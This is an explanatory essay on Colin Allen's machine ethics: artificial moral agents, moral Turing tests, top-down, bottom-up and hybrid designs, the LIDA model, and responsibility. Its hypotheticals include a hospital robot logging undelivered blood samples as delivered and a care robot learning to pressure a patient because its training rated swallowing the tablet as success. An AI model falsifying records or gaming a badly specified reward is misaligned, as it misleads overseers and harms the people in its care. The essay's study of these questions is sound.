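# Colin Allen on Artificial Moral Agents and Moral Machines

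## Who is Colin Allen, and what did he ask of machines?

Colin Allen is a philosopher of cognitive science who helped found machine ethics, the study of how to build machines whose own decisions are morally acceptable. He made his name in the field with the article "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000), written with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, and the book *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009), written with Wendell Wallach, who worked on technology and ethics at Yale. "Artificial moral agent", or AMA, is Allen's term for a machine that takes moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. The term covers quite limited systems as well as any future machine that equals a human being.

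Allen has spent most of his career studying animals. He earned a first degree in philosophy at University College London in 1982 and a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1989. In his early papers he asked what it would take to show that an animal has concepts. *Species of Mind* (1997), written with the biologist Marc Bekoff, is about cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds through natural behaviour. His curriculum vitae also lists papers on the feeding decisions of jays, the gaze of dogs and the nature of animal pain, as well as an introduction to Lisp, a programming language long used in AI research. He taught at Texas A&M University from 1989, at Indiana University from 2004 and at the University of Pittsburgh from 2017, and he has been at the University of California, Santa Barbara, since 2023.

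He came to machine ethics more or less by invitation. Allen, in the 2010 interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that an AI journal had just asked him for an article. One of the luminaries of AI, whom he did not name, had drawn up a list of topics on which philosophers could help, and how to make a machine behave ethically was on it. Allen had taken a good many postgraduate courses in computer science, specialising in AI, so the technical side did not put him off. The ethics was another matter. "I am not an ethicist!" he told the interviewer, and years later, on a Carnegie Council podcast, he still hesitated over the word. So before anything else he took the idea to Varner, a colleague who was an ethicist, and Varner agreed to be a co-author. Their opening question was a programmer's question about moral philosophy: could a computer actually work out what Kant's theory,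 or Bentham's, says to do? (Kant tested an act by asking whether everyone could follow the rule behind it; Bentham added up the happiness and suffering it would cause.)

### The case for building ethics into machines

The "Prolegomena" was mostly about whether and how to build artificial moral agents. Six years later, *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit 2006) gave the fullest short statement of why. It starts with the trolley case, introduced by Philippa Foot in 1967, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it down a branch line, where it will kill one. By 2006 driverless trains were common at airports and had begun to appear on the metro systems of Paris and Copenhagen. The article asks whether such a train, given the information that five railway workers stood on one track and a child on the other, should use that information to decide where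 to go. It calls the driverless trains of the day "ethically oblivious". Their software did not distinguish between a worker, a child and an empty track.

Machines already make choices that can hurt people. Industrial robots had injured and killed workers, and a search engine might collect legally private data without the user's knowledge. Allen gave a milder example from his own experience. He drove from Texas to California without using one of his credit cards until he was close to the Pacific, and the first petrol pump he tried it on refused it. The card company's computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious because it was almost 2,000 miles from home and he hadn't used the card along the way. He telephoned, and a person listened to his explanation and removed the flag. Allen and his coauthors admit that a refused tank of fuel does little harm, but they ask how a family would feel if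 an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation.

Allen and his co-authors thought designers were less and less able to settle all such cases beforehand. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, different companies make its parts, and perhaps no single person or group fully grasps how the whole will respond to new inputs. It helps if engineers reflect on the values they are building in, and Allen and his co-authors welcomed the movement that encouraged this, but such reflection does not cover situations that none of the designers imagined.

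Ordinary product safety is not enough either. A toaster that catches fire is not to blame, though its designers may be, and the same is true of an autonomous system that does harm unknowingly. But the machine's blamelessness does not protect the person harmed. Allen and colleagues conclude that a machine needs some way to register that an option could do harm, and to choose accordingly, if it is to limit harm in situations its makers did not foresee.

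The authors asked only that machines act as if they were moral agents. They set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical, and they disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program would have a mind. Allen also thought work could begin before moral philosophers settled their disputes. Whether you are "a utilitarian or Kantian, Christian or Buddhist", he said in the interview, you can agree that it is bad to stab the stranger next to you on the train, and that people we harm have at least an initial claim against us. He complained that most of the machines then making harmful decisions had no means of taking the harm into account.

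The weak step in the argument is the move from the claim that designers cannot foresee everything to the conclusion that machines must weigh harm for themselves. Designers could instead fence the track, or keep a person in the cab, as London did on its automated Central Line. Allen and his co-authors partly accept this, writing that if there turn out to be clear limits on anyone's ability to develop or manage AMAs, attention should turn to more human intervention. They still argue for moral machines because they predict that autonomous systems "are coming whether we like it or not". That prediction has held up well, but it makes their case depend on a decision to deploy autonomous machines, which they treat as more or less made. They even count it as an advantage that a capacity for moral decisions would let industry use machines in settings "that might otherwise be considered too risky",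 which a sceptic could take as a warning.

### Three levels of morality

Machines differ in how much moral capacity they need. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen describe that capacity along two dimensions. Autonomy is how far a machine operates without human oversight, and ethical sensitivity is how far it can detect the morally relevant features of a situation. They use these dimensions to distinguish three levels of moral capacity.

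Operational morality is moral behaviour that designers have settled in advance, so the machine does no moral reasoning itself. It suits machines with few options in fairly closed environments, like an airport shuttle train. The train can go, stop, or open and close its doors. Its engineers can list the situations that matter, such as a passenger in the doorway or a suitcase on the line, and fix the right response to each.

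A machine with functional morality has some capacity of its own, however limited, to detect what matters morally and choose accordingly. Wallach and Allen compared machines on two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to moral values. They credited an aircraft's autopilot with a degree of functional morality because it has a good deal more autonomy than the shuttle train, though very little sensitivity to moral values. A program that advises hospital staff on whether a patient has properly consented would be nearly the reverse, since it responds to morally loaded facts but can only advise. Allen wanted autonomy and sensitivity to grow together. In 2010 he saw autonomy rising, as machines worked in more open environments and with more options, while only a few projects addressed sensitivity.

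Full moral agency means the moral capacities and responsibilities of a normal adult human. Machines at this level existed only in fiction, and the 2006 article expresses the hope for a less murderous counterpart to HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*. Allen called it an open question whether there are any limits to what machines can do, but said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren were not surrounded by robots able to do anything a person can. He did not want work on functional morality to wait for such robots. LessWrong's *machine ethics* page quotes the book's line that functional morality is already necessary "even if full moral agency for machines is a long way off". Whether functional morality counts as agency is a separate question, which critics have pressed hard.

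Allen said there were no "hard and fast distinctions" between these categories. On his account, functional morality requires both autonomy and ethical sensitivity, so an autopilot, which has plenty of autonomy but almost no ethical sensitivity, barely qualifies. His work on animals seems to have made him comfortable with such in-between cases. He at first treated his work on animals and his work on machines as separate projects, but came to think that each had something to offer the other. Animals share food, groom one another and build up something like trust over time, and as far as anyone knows they do it without reflective deliberation. A good deal of human decency does not come from explicit reasoning either. Animals, he said, give some idea of what is possible for machines that are not full moral agents.

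### How to tell whether a machine has succeeded

If moral philosophers cannot agree on what makes an act right, it is hard to say when an engineer has built a machine that acts rightly. In the "Prolegomena", Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a test that doesn't require choosing between Kant's and Bentham's theories first. They adapted it from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The Moral Turing Test restricts the conversation to morality. If judges cannot identify the machine more often than chance, it is a moral agent by this criterion.

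The drawback of such a test is that an immoral but articulate person could pass it, while a decent person who is bad at explaining decency might fail. So the three authors described a second version, based on conduct. The judge receives pairs of descriptions of morally significant things that a human and a machine have actually done, with every clue to their identity removed. The machine fails if the judge can identify it at a rate above chance. But a machine might fail this version because it consistently behaves better than the human. In the third version, the comparative Moral Turing Test (cMTT), the judge therefore says whether one agent is less moral than the other, and the machine passes unless the judge picks it as the less moral one.

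Suppose a hospital has a porter and a delivery robot, and on different nights each comes upon a patient who has fallen in a corridor. The judge reads two reports. Agent A called a nurse, waited for the nurse to arrive and delivered the medicines nine minutes late. Agent B went round the patient, delivered on time and mentioned the fall afterwards. Most judges would call B less moral. The robot therefore loses this comparison if it is B and wins if it is A, even if the judge guessed that only a robot would wait so patiently. Under the second version, that guess would have counted against the robot.

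In another pair from the same hospital, the robot and the porter each dropped a tray of blood samples and logged it as delivered. The judge sees no moral difference between them, so the robot passes despite having falsified a medical record. The main weakness of the comparative test is that it allows any wrong that humans also commit. The way one adds up the verdicts can make this worse. If the robot did better than the porter in twelve of twenty pairs, equally well in five and worse in three, a simple tally would pass it even if one of the three involved a patient left on the floor. A stricter rule would fail the robot for a single lost comparison. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, read the cMTT in roughly this way, as a test of which agent is "unfailingly more moral". But even the strict rule would allow the false record,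 because the porter falsified one too.

Allen acknowledged in the 2006 article that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard for AMAs. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm agree that it seems reasonable to demand more of a robot than of a person, since people want robots to be reliable and free of the distractions that lead humans astray. A flaw in the robot's program is also repeated in every copy of the robot, whereas a porter's lapse is confined to one person. But if the standard is higher than ordinary human conduct, somebody has to specify it, which brings back the disagreement between moral theories that the test was supposed to avoid.

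Other critics would drop the test altogether. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, prefer verification. They want engineers to design systems whose decisions rest on explicitly represented norms that inspectors can check. This would help in the case of the blood samples, where we need to know why the robot logged a delivery that never happened, and comparing it with the porter can't tell us. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that all versions of the test measure skill with moral language, since even the second uses descriptions of actions rather than the actions themselves. That seems to me an overstatement only if one forgets what is being described.

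The objection goes too far. The descriptions in the "Prolegomena" report things that the human and the machine really did, so the machine has to act before there is anything to describe. But the objection is right that a judge who reads a report depends on what the report includes. The debate continues. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test* in 2024, Diane Proudfoot discussed it the same year, and Bohn replied in 2025.

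For more than two decades, nobody seems to have run the test systematically. Then Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried a version on 286 American adults. The participants read ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money, was or was not wrong. An undergraduate had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had written the other. The researchers used the best of the students' answers to make the comparison harder for GPT-4. Before participants knew that a computer was involved, they rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, participants identified it more often than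 chance.

GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the original one, and Aharoni and colleagues suspect that it failed because its answers seemed too good. This same possibility had led Allen and his co-authors to the comparative version. However, the result is weak evidence about moral machines, because GPT-4 only commented on what other people had done. This brings back the bias towards talk that the comparative version was meant to remove. The researchers concluded with concern that people may accept bad moral guidance because it reads well.

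### A field forms

Others had thought about ethical machines before Allen. Peter Danielson had written about virtuous robots for virtual games in 1992, and James Gips had published "Towards the Ethical Robot" in 1995. In the following decade, people interested in the subject began to meet. In November 2005 the AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held a symposium on machine ethics, where Allen, Wallach and Smit presented a paper on ways of modelling human moral faculties. Other contributors presented a learning program for questions of informed consent, a scheme for mechanising the logic of obligation and a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions. "Why Machine Ethics?" followed in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The article reappeared in the 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*, where Anderson and Anderson (2011) used the driverless train to summarise it in their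 *Introduction* to the part on the importance of the field.

*Moral Machines* grew out of articles that Wallach and Allen had been writing together and with others. It covers software agents on computer networks as well as physical machines, and in Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach explains that he and Allen coined the word "(ro)bots" to include both. One question in the book is whether designers should work from explicit principles, from learning or from both. Korean and Chinese translations came out in 2015 and 2017. Wallach and Allen also kept a blog, also called Moral Machines, on artificial moral agents and computational ethics. In December 2011, Allen wrote about the subject for a general audience in an essay for the *New York Times* website.

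Peter Singer's *Wired for War* came out just after the book, followed by Ron Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which Allen described as the first book to give a design specification for robots capable of lethal force. Allen spoke of "a small explosion of interest", though he wanted readers to see that the issues went far beyond the battlefield. Some people assumed that he meant human-level AI and dismissed the subject as science fiction, and others thought he was asking whether robots deserve rights. Allen wanted instead to talk about what was likely to happen in the next ten years or so.

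## How did Allen think a machine could be made to act morally?

Allen thought there were two basic ways to build a moral machine and that neither would be enough alone. In the top-down approach, engineers make the machine follow an explicit moral theory or set of rules. In the bottom-up approach, they let moral behaviour emerge from learning, evolution or development, without first writing in a moral theory. A hybrid combines fast, learned responses with explicit principles that can evaluate and correct them. Allen, Smit and Wallach discussed these strategies, and the different criteria of success that suit each, in *Artificial Morality* (2005). They returned to the subject in 2008.

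An invented case makes the designs easier to compare. A care robot brings a patient, Mrs Hale, her blood-pressure tablet every evening, and one night she refuses it.

### Top-down: working out the right answer

Suppose the robot's designers are utilitarians, so it must choose the act with the best total consequences. It has four options: wait, ask again, leave the tablet on the table or call a nurse. Mrs Hale may respond to each by taking the tablet, refusing again or becoming upset. Looking one step ahead gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible outcomes. After each outcome the robot has to choose again, so two steps give 144 and *n* steps give 12ⁿ. Ten steps give about 62 billion. A computer that could assess a billion outcomes a second would need about a minute for ten steps, but roughly 120,000 years for twenty.

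The robot must also estimate how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be for Mrs Hale, the nurse and the patients waiting down the corridor, which is harder than counting the outcomes. Allen and colleagues argued in 2006 that some key ethical principles seem computationally intractable because the consequences of any action are essentially limitless. Allen later called this a "computational black hole".

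Chess programs face the same kind of explosion and play superbly, because they ignore most lines of play and estimate the value of the positions they reach. A care robot could do something similar, so the argument rules out exact calculation but not estimation. Unlike a chess game, though, the robot's task has no set end or agreed result, so someone has to decide how far ahead it should look and whose welfare it should count. Later researchers have tried to describe the difficulty more precisely. Jakob Stenseke has analysed ethical theories using complexity theory, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault describe moral problems by how many beings matter in them and how much inference it takes to work out how those beings affect one another.

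Kant's test, the categorical imperative, looks easier to compute because the robot doesn't have to forecast everything that will happen. Suppose the robot considers hiding the tablet in Mrs Hale's yoghurt. Its principle might be "deceive patients when it is good for their health". If every carer acted on that, patients would become suspicious of their food and the trick would stop working, so the principle fails. But the robot must know how patients react to widespread deception to reach this conclusion. It also has to describe its own principle correctly. "Deceive a patient who will never find out" might pass, and Kant left no mechanical procedure for choosing between the two descriptions.

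Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), concluded that every top-down theory runs into some version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter to a decision. To apply any of these theories, a machine needs knowledge of human psychology and of the effects of actions, and it must also judge whether it has enough information to begin.

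Allen had written about the subject on his own in "Calculated Morality: Ethical Computing in the Limit" (2002), which Wallach and colleagues cite for the term "computational ethics" as a name for the field. The title seems to be a play on an idea from computability theory. A procedure computes an answer "in the limit" if it keeps revising its guess and eventually settles on the right one. It may never signal that it has settled, so such an answer is of little use to a robot that has to act at a patient's bedside.

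Designers could give up on grand theories and write plain rules, such as "respect a refusal" and "prevent harm to the patient". These rules conflict when a refusal would harm the patient. The designers could make them soft constraints, which the robot may stretch when other goals are pressing, but then they would need a formula for how far. Allen and colleagues thought this kind of approach would produce a "bounded morality", inoffensive as long as every situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. They also saw a problem for philosophy, asking how an ethical theory can give people enough guidance if nobody can turn it into a program.

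Allen acknowledged that rules make a machine's ethical commitments explicit and that the machine can cite them to explain what it did. But a reviewer of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought that Allen and Wallach had given up on rules too quickly. In the book they call top-down theorising "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions", but the reviewer pointed to a working program by Luís Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. Very different populations share certain judgements about trolley cases, and Pereira and Saptawijaya found these consistent with the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits causing harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it. They implemented the principle in a logic program that could give people reasons for its choices.

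The example shows that a designer can program a moral principle without programming the whole of utilitarianism. Allen's remarks on Ron Arkin's military robots suggest how he might have replied. Allen said that Arkin could treat the rules of war as known and fixed because he considered only robots engaging identifiable enemies on a well-defined battlefield. A trolley problem also comes with the options, victims and outcomes already listed, whereas Mrs Hale's robot has to work them out itself. So the reviewer is probably right about narrow tasks, and the book's pessimism applies best to machines with more general tasks.

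### Bottom-up: evolving or learning it

A bottom-up designer may use a moral theory to specify what the machine should achieve, but not to control how it decides. Evolution is one source of ideas for this approach. Allen, Smit and Wallach cited work by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton, by Peter Danielson, and by Brian Skyrms on how cooperation can arise among agents who meet repeatedly.

In the standard game, two agents each choose to cooperate or cheat. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cheating always scores higher in a single round. Now suppose the agents play ten rounds, and some are reciprocators, which cooperate at first and then copy their partner's last move. Two reciprocators get 30 points each, and two constant cheats get 10 each. When a constant cheat plays a reciprocator,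 the cheat gets 14 and the reciprocator gets 9. If agents meet at random and higher scorers leave more copies of themselves, reciprocators will spread once they make up more than one in seventeen of the population, even though nobody has given any agent a rule about fairness.

However, these agents have evolved to cooperate with partners who can return the favor, and a bedridden patient cannot do that for a robot. The designer would need to reward something closer to decency, and it is hard to say what. Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would describe "the survival of the 'most moral'" to an evolutionary program. He also noted that greed may be essential to evolution. An ordinary computer has no greed unless somebody programs it in, so evolving an agent could remove one of the few moral advantages that machines start with.

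Learning from cases avoids some of this. Engineers could train Mrs Hale's robot on thousands of earlier refusals, with nurses' verdicts on how staff handled them. It might learn to treat a calm "not tonight" differently from confusion about which tablet is which, even if no rule-writer had thought of the difference. Allen liked bottom-up methods for this ability to adapt and generalise from limited information. But the robot learns to do whatever was rated well. If the records count an evening as a success whenever the patient swallows the tablet, it may learn to pressure her until she gives in.

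It may be impossible to tell why a machine that has learned its behavior acted as it did, since complex learned systems often produce outcomes that nobody can explain. A long run of good behavior doesn't guarantee that it will continue. Allen and colleagues thought that imitating child development might be the most practicable route to machine ethics, but they pointed out that this process is unreliable at producing moral human beings.

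### The hybrid

Allen and Wallach took Aristotle's account of virtue as a model for combining the two approaches. We can describe honesty or kindness explicitly, but people seem to acquire these traits through practice. *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), a chapter of *Moral Machines*, therefore treats virtues as a hybrid. The chapter considers whether connectionist networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of the links between simple units, could be trained to tell right from wrong.

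In the 2010 interview, Allen described a machine with a trained "reactive layer" that quickly gives basically sound responses. The machine would then evaluate what happened against explicit principles. If it learned that it had harmed someone or violated a right, it should retrain its reactions or reform the principles. He thought rules alone would not be enough, because a good robot must sometimes break a rule like "never borrow a tool without asking".

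Mrs Hale's hybrid robot has learned to accept a refusal, ask the reason and offer the tablet again later. One evening she says she doesn't feel like taking it, but gives in on the third offer. The next morning the robot reads in the nurse's notes that she has been dizzy since the doctor raised her dose. It reviews the evening against principles about her welfare and her right to refuse, and classes the third offer as pressure. It then adjusts its training so that it calls the nurse after a second refusal.

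This helps Mrs Hale only from the second evening onwards. With a more dangerous drug, a review the next morning could be too late. Arkin's design for military robots includes an "ethical governor", which checks an action just before the robot carries it out, and an "ethical adaptor", which updates the robot's constraints after a violation. Allen said that his own proposal was closer to the adaptor. But he accepted that an agent can ask some questions before it acts, and a hybrid would seem to need a governor as well for irreversible harms. He also admitted that getting a machine to revise its own reactions and principles was a very hard problem, and said this was perhaps where the project did "slide down the slope into science fiction".

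The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubted that principles belonged in the design. He is known for moral particularism, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may not do so in another. In 2011 he replied to Allen in *The Future of Moral Machines*, an online forum on Allen's *New York Times* essay. Allen had opened the essay by talking about machines that follow moral principles, and Dancy called this "a piece of optional theory". He argued that we want a machine that picks the response a wise or virtuous person would pick. People who understand negligence can recognise it case by case, without general criteria, which is why American law leaves the question to juries. Dancy thought that connectionist machines might learn from cases much as children do, and that engineers might copy the resulting competence from one machine to another, which is impossible with children.

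Allen agreed with most of this. He quoted two sentences cut from his essay, in which he suggested that the main role of ethical theories may be to identify dimensions for judging actions afterwards, and that they need not supply an agent's reasons for acting at the time. He also agreed that no higher principle settles every conflict. But he defended rules of thumb such as "maximise overall well-being", which point to things that mattered before and might matter again. In Mrs Hale's case, a robot following such a rule would check whether the tablet is making her ill, but the rule would not require it to put her health above her refusal.

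Allen took Dancy to be saying that we have no idea how to build machines with subtle judgement, and objected that this was too pessimistic. Dancy answered that he had meant only machines that follow moral principles in the right sort of way. By the end the two were close, but their agreement leaves a problem for the hybrid. If no principle decides between Mrs Hale's welfare and her right to refuse, the robot can find on review that both were at stake, but something else has to determine how it retrains.

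### Detecting feelings and displaying them

Allen thought that functional morality requires a machine to detect the emotions of the people it deals with. Their reactions are part of the evidence it can use to review its actions. Other things being equal, a robot that makes someone angry or sad needs to re-evaluate what it did. But Allen did not want robots to back down whenever someone was displeased, or to do whatever it takes to please people. For example, the robot may have been right to call a nurse even if Mrs Hale is furious about it.

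He was more worried about machines that display emotion. Kismet and Nexi, two robots built at MIT, could respond to a sad face by looking sad. A person who sees this may assume that the robot has more empathy than it does, which is dangerous if the robot can't help with whatever is causing the sadness.

A harder question was whether a moral machine needs anything like emotions of its own. The Stoics thought that emotion interferes with good moral judgement, and Arkin hoped that robots without fear or anger would commit fewer war crimes than soldiers. Allen and colleagues cited more recent work suggesting that rational behaviour depends on emotional input. They thought the only way to find out how well a machine could act morally without such input was to try to build one.

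### LIDA: a hybrid in detail

The most detailed design Allen co-authored was based on LIDA, a model of the mind developed by Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis. LIDA builds on psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for attention. Wallach and colleagues set out to show that a machine could make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for any other decision.

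LIDA runs in rapid cycles, each beginning with perception. It detects simple features, then recognises objects, situations and feelings. It retrieves related memories and combines them with what it has perceived into a model of its current situation. Because the model usually contains too much to deal with at once, small programs called attention codelets gather pieces of it into coalitions, which compete for attention. Feelings, which LIDA represents as positive or negative values of varying strength, help a coalition to win.

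LIDA then broadcasts the contents of the winning coalition to the rest of the system. The broadcast activates templates in memory that each link a context to an action and its expected result. The agent selects one action and carries it out. Wallach and colleagues estimated that a cycle takes about 300 milliseconds in people, and that cycles overlap, so five to ten occur every second.

On this account, most decisions, including most moral ones, take a single cycle. Unfamiliar situations call for deliberation, which takes many cycles. In the paper's example, your company has bought Adobe Photoshop, and you have got used to it at work and feel like copying it onto your Mac at home. A codelet acting as a "proposer" wins the competition for attention, and the idea comes to mind, which starts a timer. If the timer runs out before any objection appears, you will probably copy the program.

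But you associate copying with stealing, so the proposal calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal" from memory. An "objector" codelet brings the rule to attention, which stops and resets the timer. A "supporter" codelet then brings up the fact that you would use the program for company work, and the timer starts again. Another objection follows because you would also use it for your own projects. To keep this from going on forever, each restart allows a little less time, and each codelet loses some strength whenever it succeeds in getting attention.

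Principles and habits influence each other. If LIDA applies the rule often enough, it can form a new category, "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", and link it to bad feelings. After that, the rule can stop the proposal from arising. Once the agent has acted, another codelet compares the result with what the agent expected, and the difference strengthens or weakens the behaviour.

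This account is admirably specific about how a moral rule could enter a decision. It is less convincing about how the morally right choice would win, because the outcome depends on strength and persistence. A strong desire for free software could outlast a weakly held rule against theft. Wallach and colleagues recognised this, calling LIDA "morally neutral" and warning that an agent built on it might act on strong impulses without considering others. They also asked whether a symbol for a feeling would influence a decision as strongly as the feeling itself.

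Much of LIDA's design had not been implemented by 2010. Its predecessor, IDA, was a working program that found new postings for US Navy sailors, but only parts of LIDA were running. LIDA could not represent what other people believe or intend, and nobody had yet designed the codelets that would pick up morally relevant information. It also did not yet have a process to monitor a deliberation and end it if it went on too long. Allen and his coauthors offered the model as a framework for experiments and did not present any test of a moral LIDA agent.

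The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews had already questioned whether machines should copy human moral psychology at all. A robot with one job may need only a simple morality. Owners already trust their dogs to follow some rules while remaining responsible for them, and the reviewer thought this experience would be more useful for the foreseeable future than a full model of human moral psychology.

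### What later researchers did with the classification

LIDA did not become the standard way to build moral machines, but the division into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches became a common way of sorting them. In *Contextualizing Artificially Intelligent Morality*, Roberts (2023) summarises a review she wrote with Laura Montoya that uses the three headings to discuss the ethics of AI from theoretical, technical and political perspectives.

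In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) turn the categories into a continuum, from morality that designers impose entirely to morality that a system infers entirely from people. They place the popular techniques at the two ends. Older systems mostly followed logical rules, while developers have more recently moved to methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a system's outputs shape its behaviour. They think too few techniques fall in the middle, where Allen expected the best designs to be.

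## Can a machine be a moral agent, and who answers for what it does?

Allen thought engineers could leave open whether a machine can be a moral agent. He and Wallach write in *Moral Machines* that "it doesn't really matter whether artificial systems are genuine moral agents", in a passage Allen posted in the 2011 forum on his *New York Times* essay. The engineering aim is the same either way, because people need advanced machines to act as much like moral agents as possible. For example, a hospital robot that takes harm into account is better than one that ignores it, even if philosophers decide that it isn't a moral agent.

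This is easier to accept when designing a robot than when assigning blame. A court deciding who pays for an injury may well care whether the robot is a full moral agent, since it could then bear some of the blame.

### Aboutness and consciousness

Allen's willingness to leave the question open fits his earlier work on animal minds. Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for a mental state's being about something. That thing need not exist, since a person can want to ride a unicorn. Franz Brentano, who revived the notion from medieval thought, held that only minds have intentionality. It matters for moral agency because agents seem to act on beliefs and desires, and a machine whose internal states are about nothing would have neither. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that the philosopher John Sullins sets three requirements for robotic moral agency: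 autonomy, intentionality and responsibility.

Some philosophers have used arguments about intentionality to exclude classes of candidates. Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language can't have beliefs, which rules out dogs. John Searle argued that a program could pass Turing's test without understanding anything, so its states are about things only in a sense borrowed from the people who use it. Daniel Dennett replied, in effect, that human intentionality is borrowed too, from the role our bodies play in the survival of our genes.

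In *Intentionality* (2001, first published in 1995), Allen wanted cognitive scientists to treat theories of intentionality as starting points for comparing people, animals and computers, and he did not choose among the theories himself. He compared the problem to the early study of gold. Chemists first identified gold by its colour, density and hardness. If they had defined gold by those properties, they would have settled in advance what they were trying to find out. Instead they used the properties to sort samples roughly, and revised the concept later when they understood atomic structure.

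For example, some philosophers doubted that we can state what a dog believes when it chases a squirrel up a tree, since "squirrel" has associations for us that it lacks for the dog. Allen answered that experiments on what dogs can tell apart would let us describe the belief without the human associations. One could test a robot similarly. If the signal that Mrs Hale's care robot uses for "refusal" also comes on when she drops her tablet, it isn't about refusal. Such tests wouldn't satisfy Searle, who would say that the robot understands nothing however well it tells things apart. Allen also accepted that research might lead scientists to abandon the notion of intentionality.

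Allen took a similar approach to consciousness. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, describe consciousness by what it does. They call whatever wins the competition for attention in LIDA at least functionally conscious. A driver, for example, may attend to the road in many of LIDA's cycles and to the radio in the ones between. They count any choice influenced by concern for its effects on others as a moral choice, and they propose that functional consciousness plays a part in most if not all such choices.

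That leaves out how anything feels. The philosopher Steve Torrance has proposed an "organic view" on which only biological organisms can be sentient, and a machine without sentience lacks the empathy that a moral agent needs. Wallach and colleagues thought this view deserved serious consideration. They accepted that a machine without feelings might fail at some moral challenges, but denied that all of them require empathy. In the forum, Allen added that some elements of consciousness are as undeniable as moral agency itself. He thought others, such as "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, were too mysterious and disputed to serve as a test of agency.

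I accept this for choosing well but not for deserving blame. We expect wrongdoers to feel remorse, and it is hard to see what it would mean to blame a machine that could never be troubled by anything it did.

Allen thinks machines could in principle be full moral agents, and Wallach doubts it. They left this disagreement out of their book, *Moral Machines*, and their practical argument didn't depend on it.

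### A contradiction in terms?

Allen and Wallach put two common complaints into the title of a 2012 chapter, "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?" The first is that machines only do what people tell them. For this reason, many of Allen's colleagues took the idea of a moral machine as a kind of joke. They thought morality was an issue only for creatures who can choose to do wrong and have to overcome the urge to do it.

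Allen had pointed out in the 2010 interview that this picture of duty struggling with selfish inclination assumes a psychology that artificial agents may not have. Sullins went further in the forum, arguing that if moral agency requires complete autonomy, free will, consciousness and all the relevant information, then no robot qualifies, but perhaps no human does either. Allen agreed that human agency may not require full-blown free will.

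Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby set a stricter standard. Their paper *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (2012) defines a moral agent as one we can appropriately hold responsible. Such an agent must produce the right results for the right reasons, and must be self-conscious and, in some substantive sense, alive. Yet they think people should sometimes treat an artefact as if it were a moral agent, and Allen asked for little more than that. Much of this dispute is about what "moral agent" means. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a weaker sense borrowed from software engineering, and that questions of rights and responsibilities do not arise for such agents.

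Other critics object to more than the name. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a mistaken idea of what ethics is. If he is right, a robot could choose the best option every time and still not be doing ethics. Allen could accept this and still prefer that robot to one that chose badly.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses a mathematical result to argue that machines can't be moral agents. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned its morality from data and must check whether an action fits all its earlier moral commitments. Since nobody can guarantee that the check will end, the drone might never decide, and Passamonti concludes that it can't be a moral agent.

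This doesn't follow. Turing's result rules out a single method for telling whether any given program will stop, but engineers can still write a particular program that always does. They could give the drone two seconds to finish its check and make it hold fire if time runs out. LIDA's designers used a timer for a similar purpose. People sometimes fail to reach a decision too, and nobody concludes that they aren't moral agents.

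### Passing the buck

The second complaint in the chapter's title is that calling machines moral agents helps people escape blame. Allen and Wallach took this seriously and answered in *Moral Machines* that if you hire a contract killer, you can't defend yourself by saying the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. Involving a second agent doesn't cancel the responsibility of the first, and they saw no reason why a machine should be different.

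The analogy with hiring a contract killer supports blaming anyone who sends out a machine to do harm. But the killer's client wants the victim dead, and the killer is a person, whom a court can also convict. Neither is true when a robot injures someone in a way that its makers didn't intend or foresee. In that case, it may be that nobody clearly deserves the blame, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

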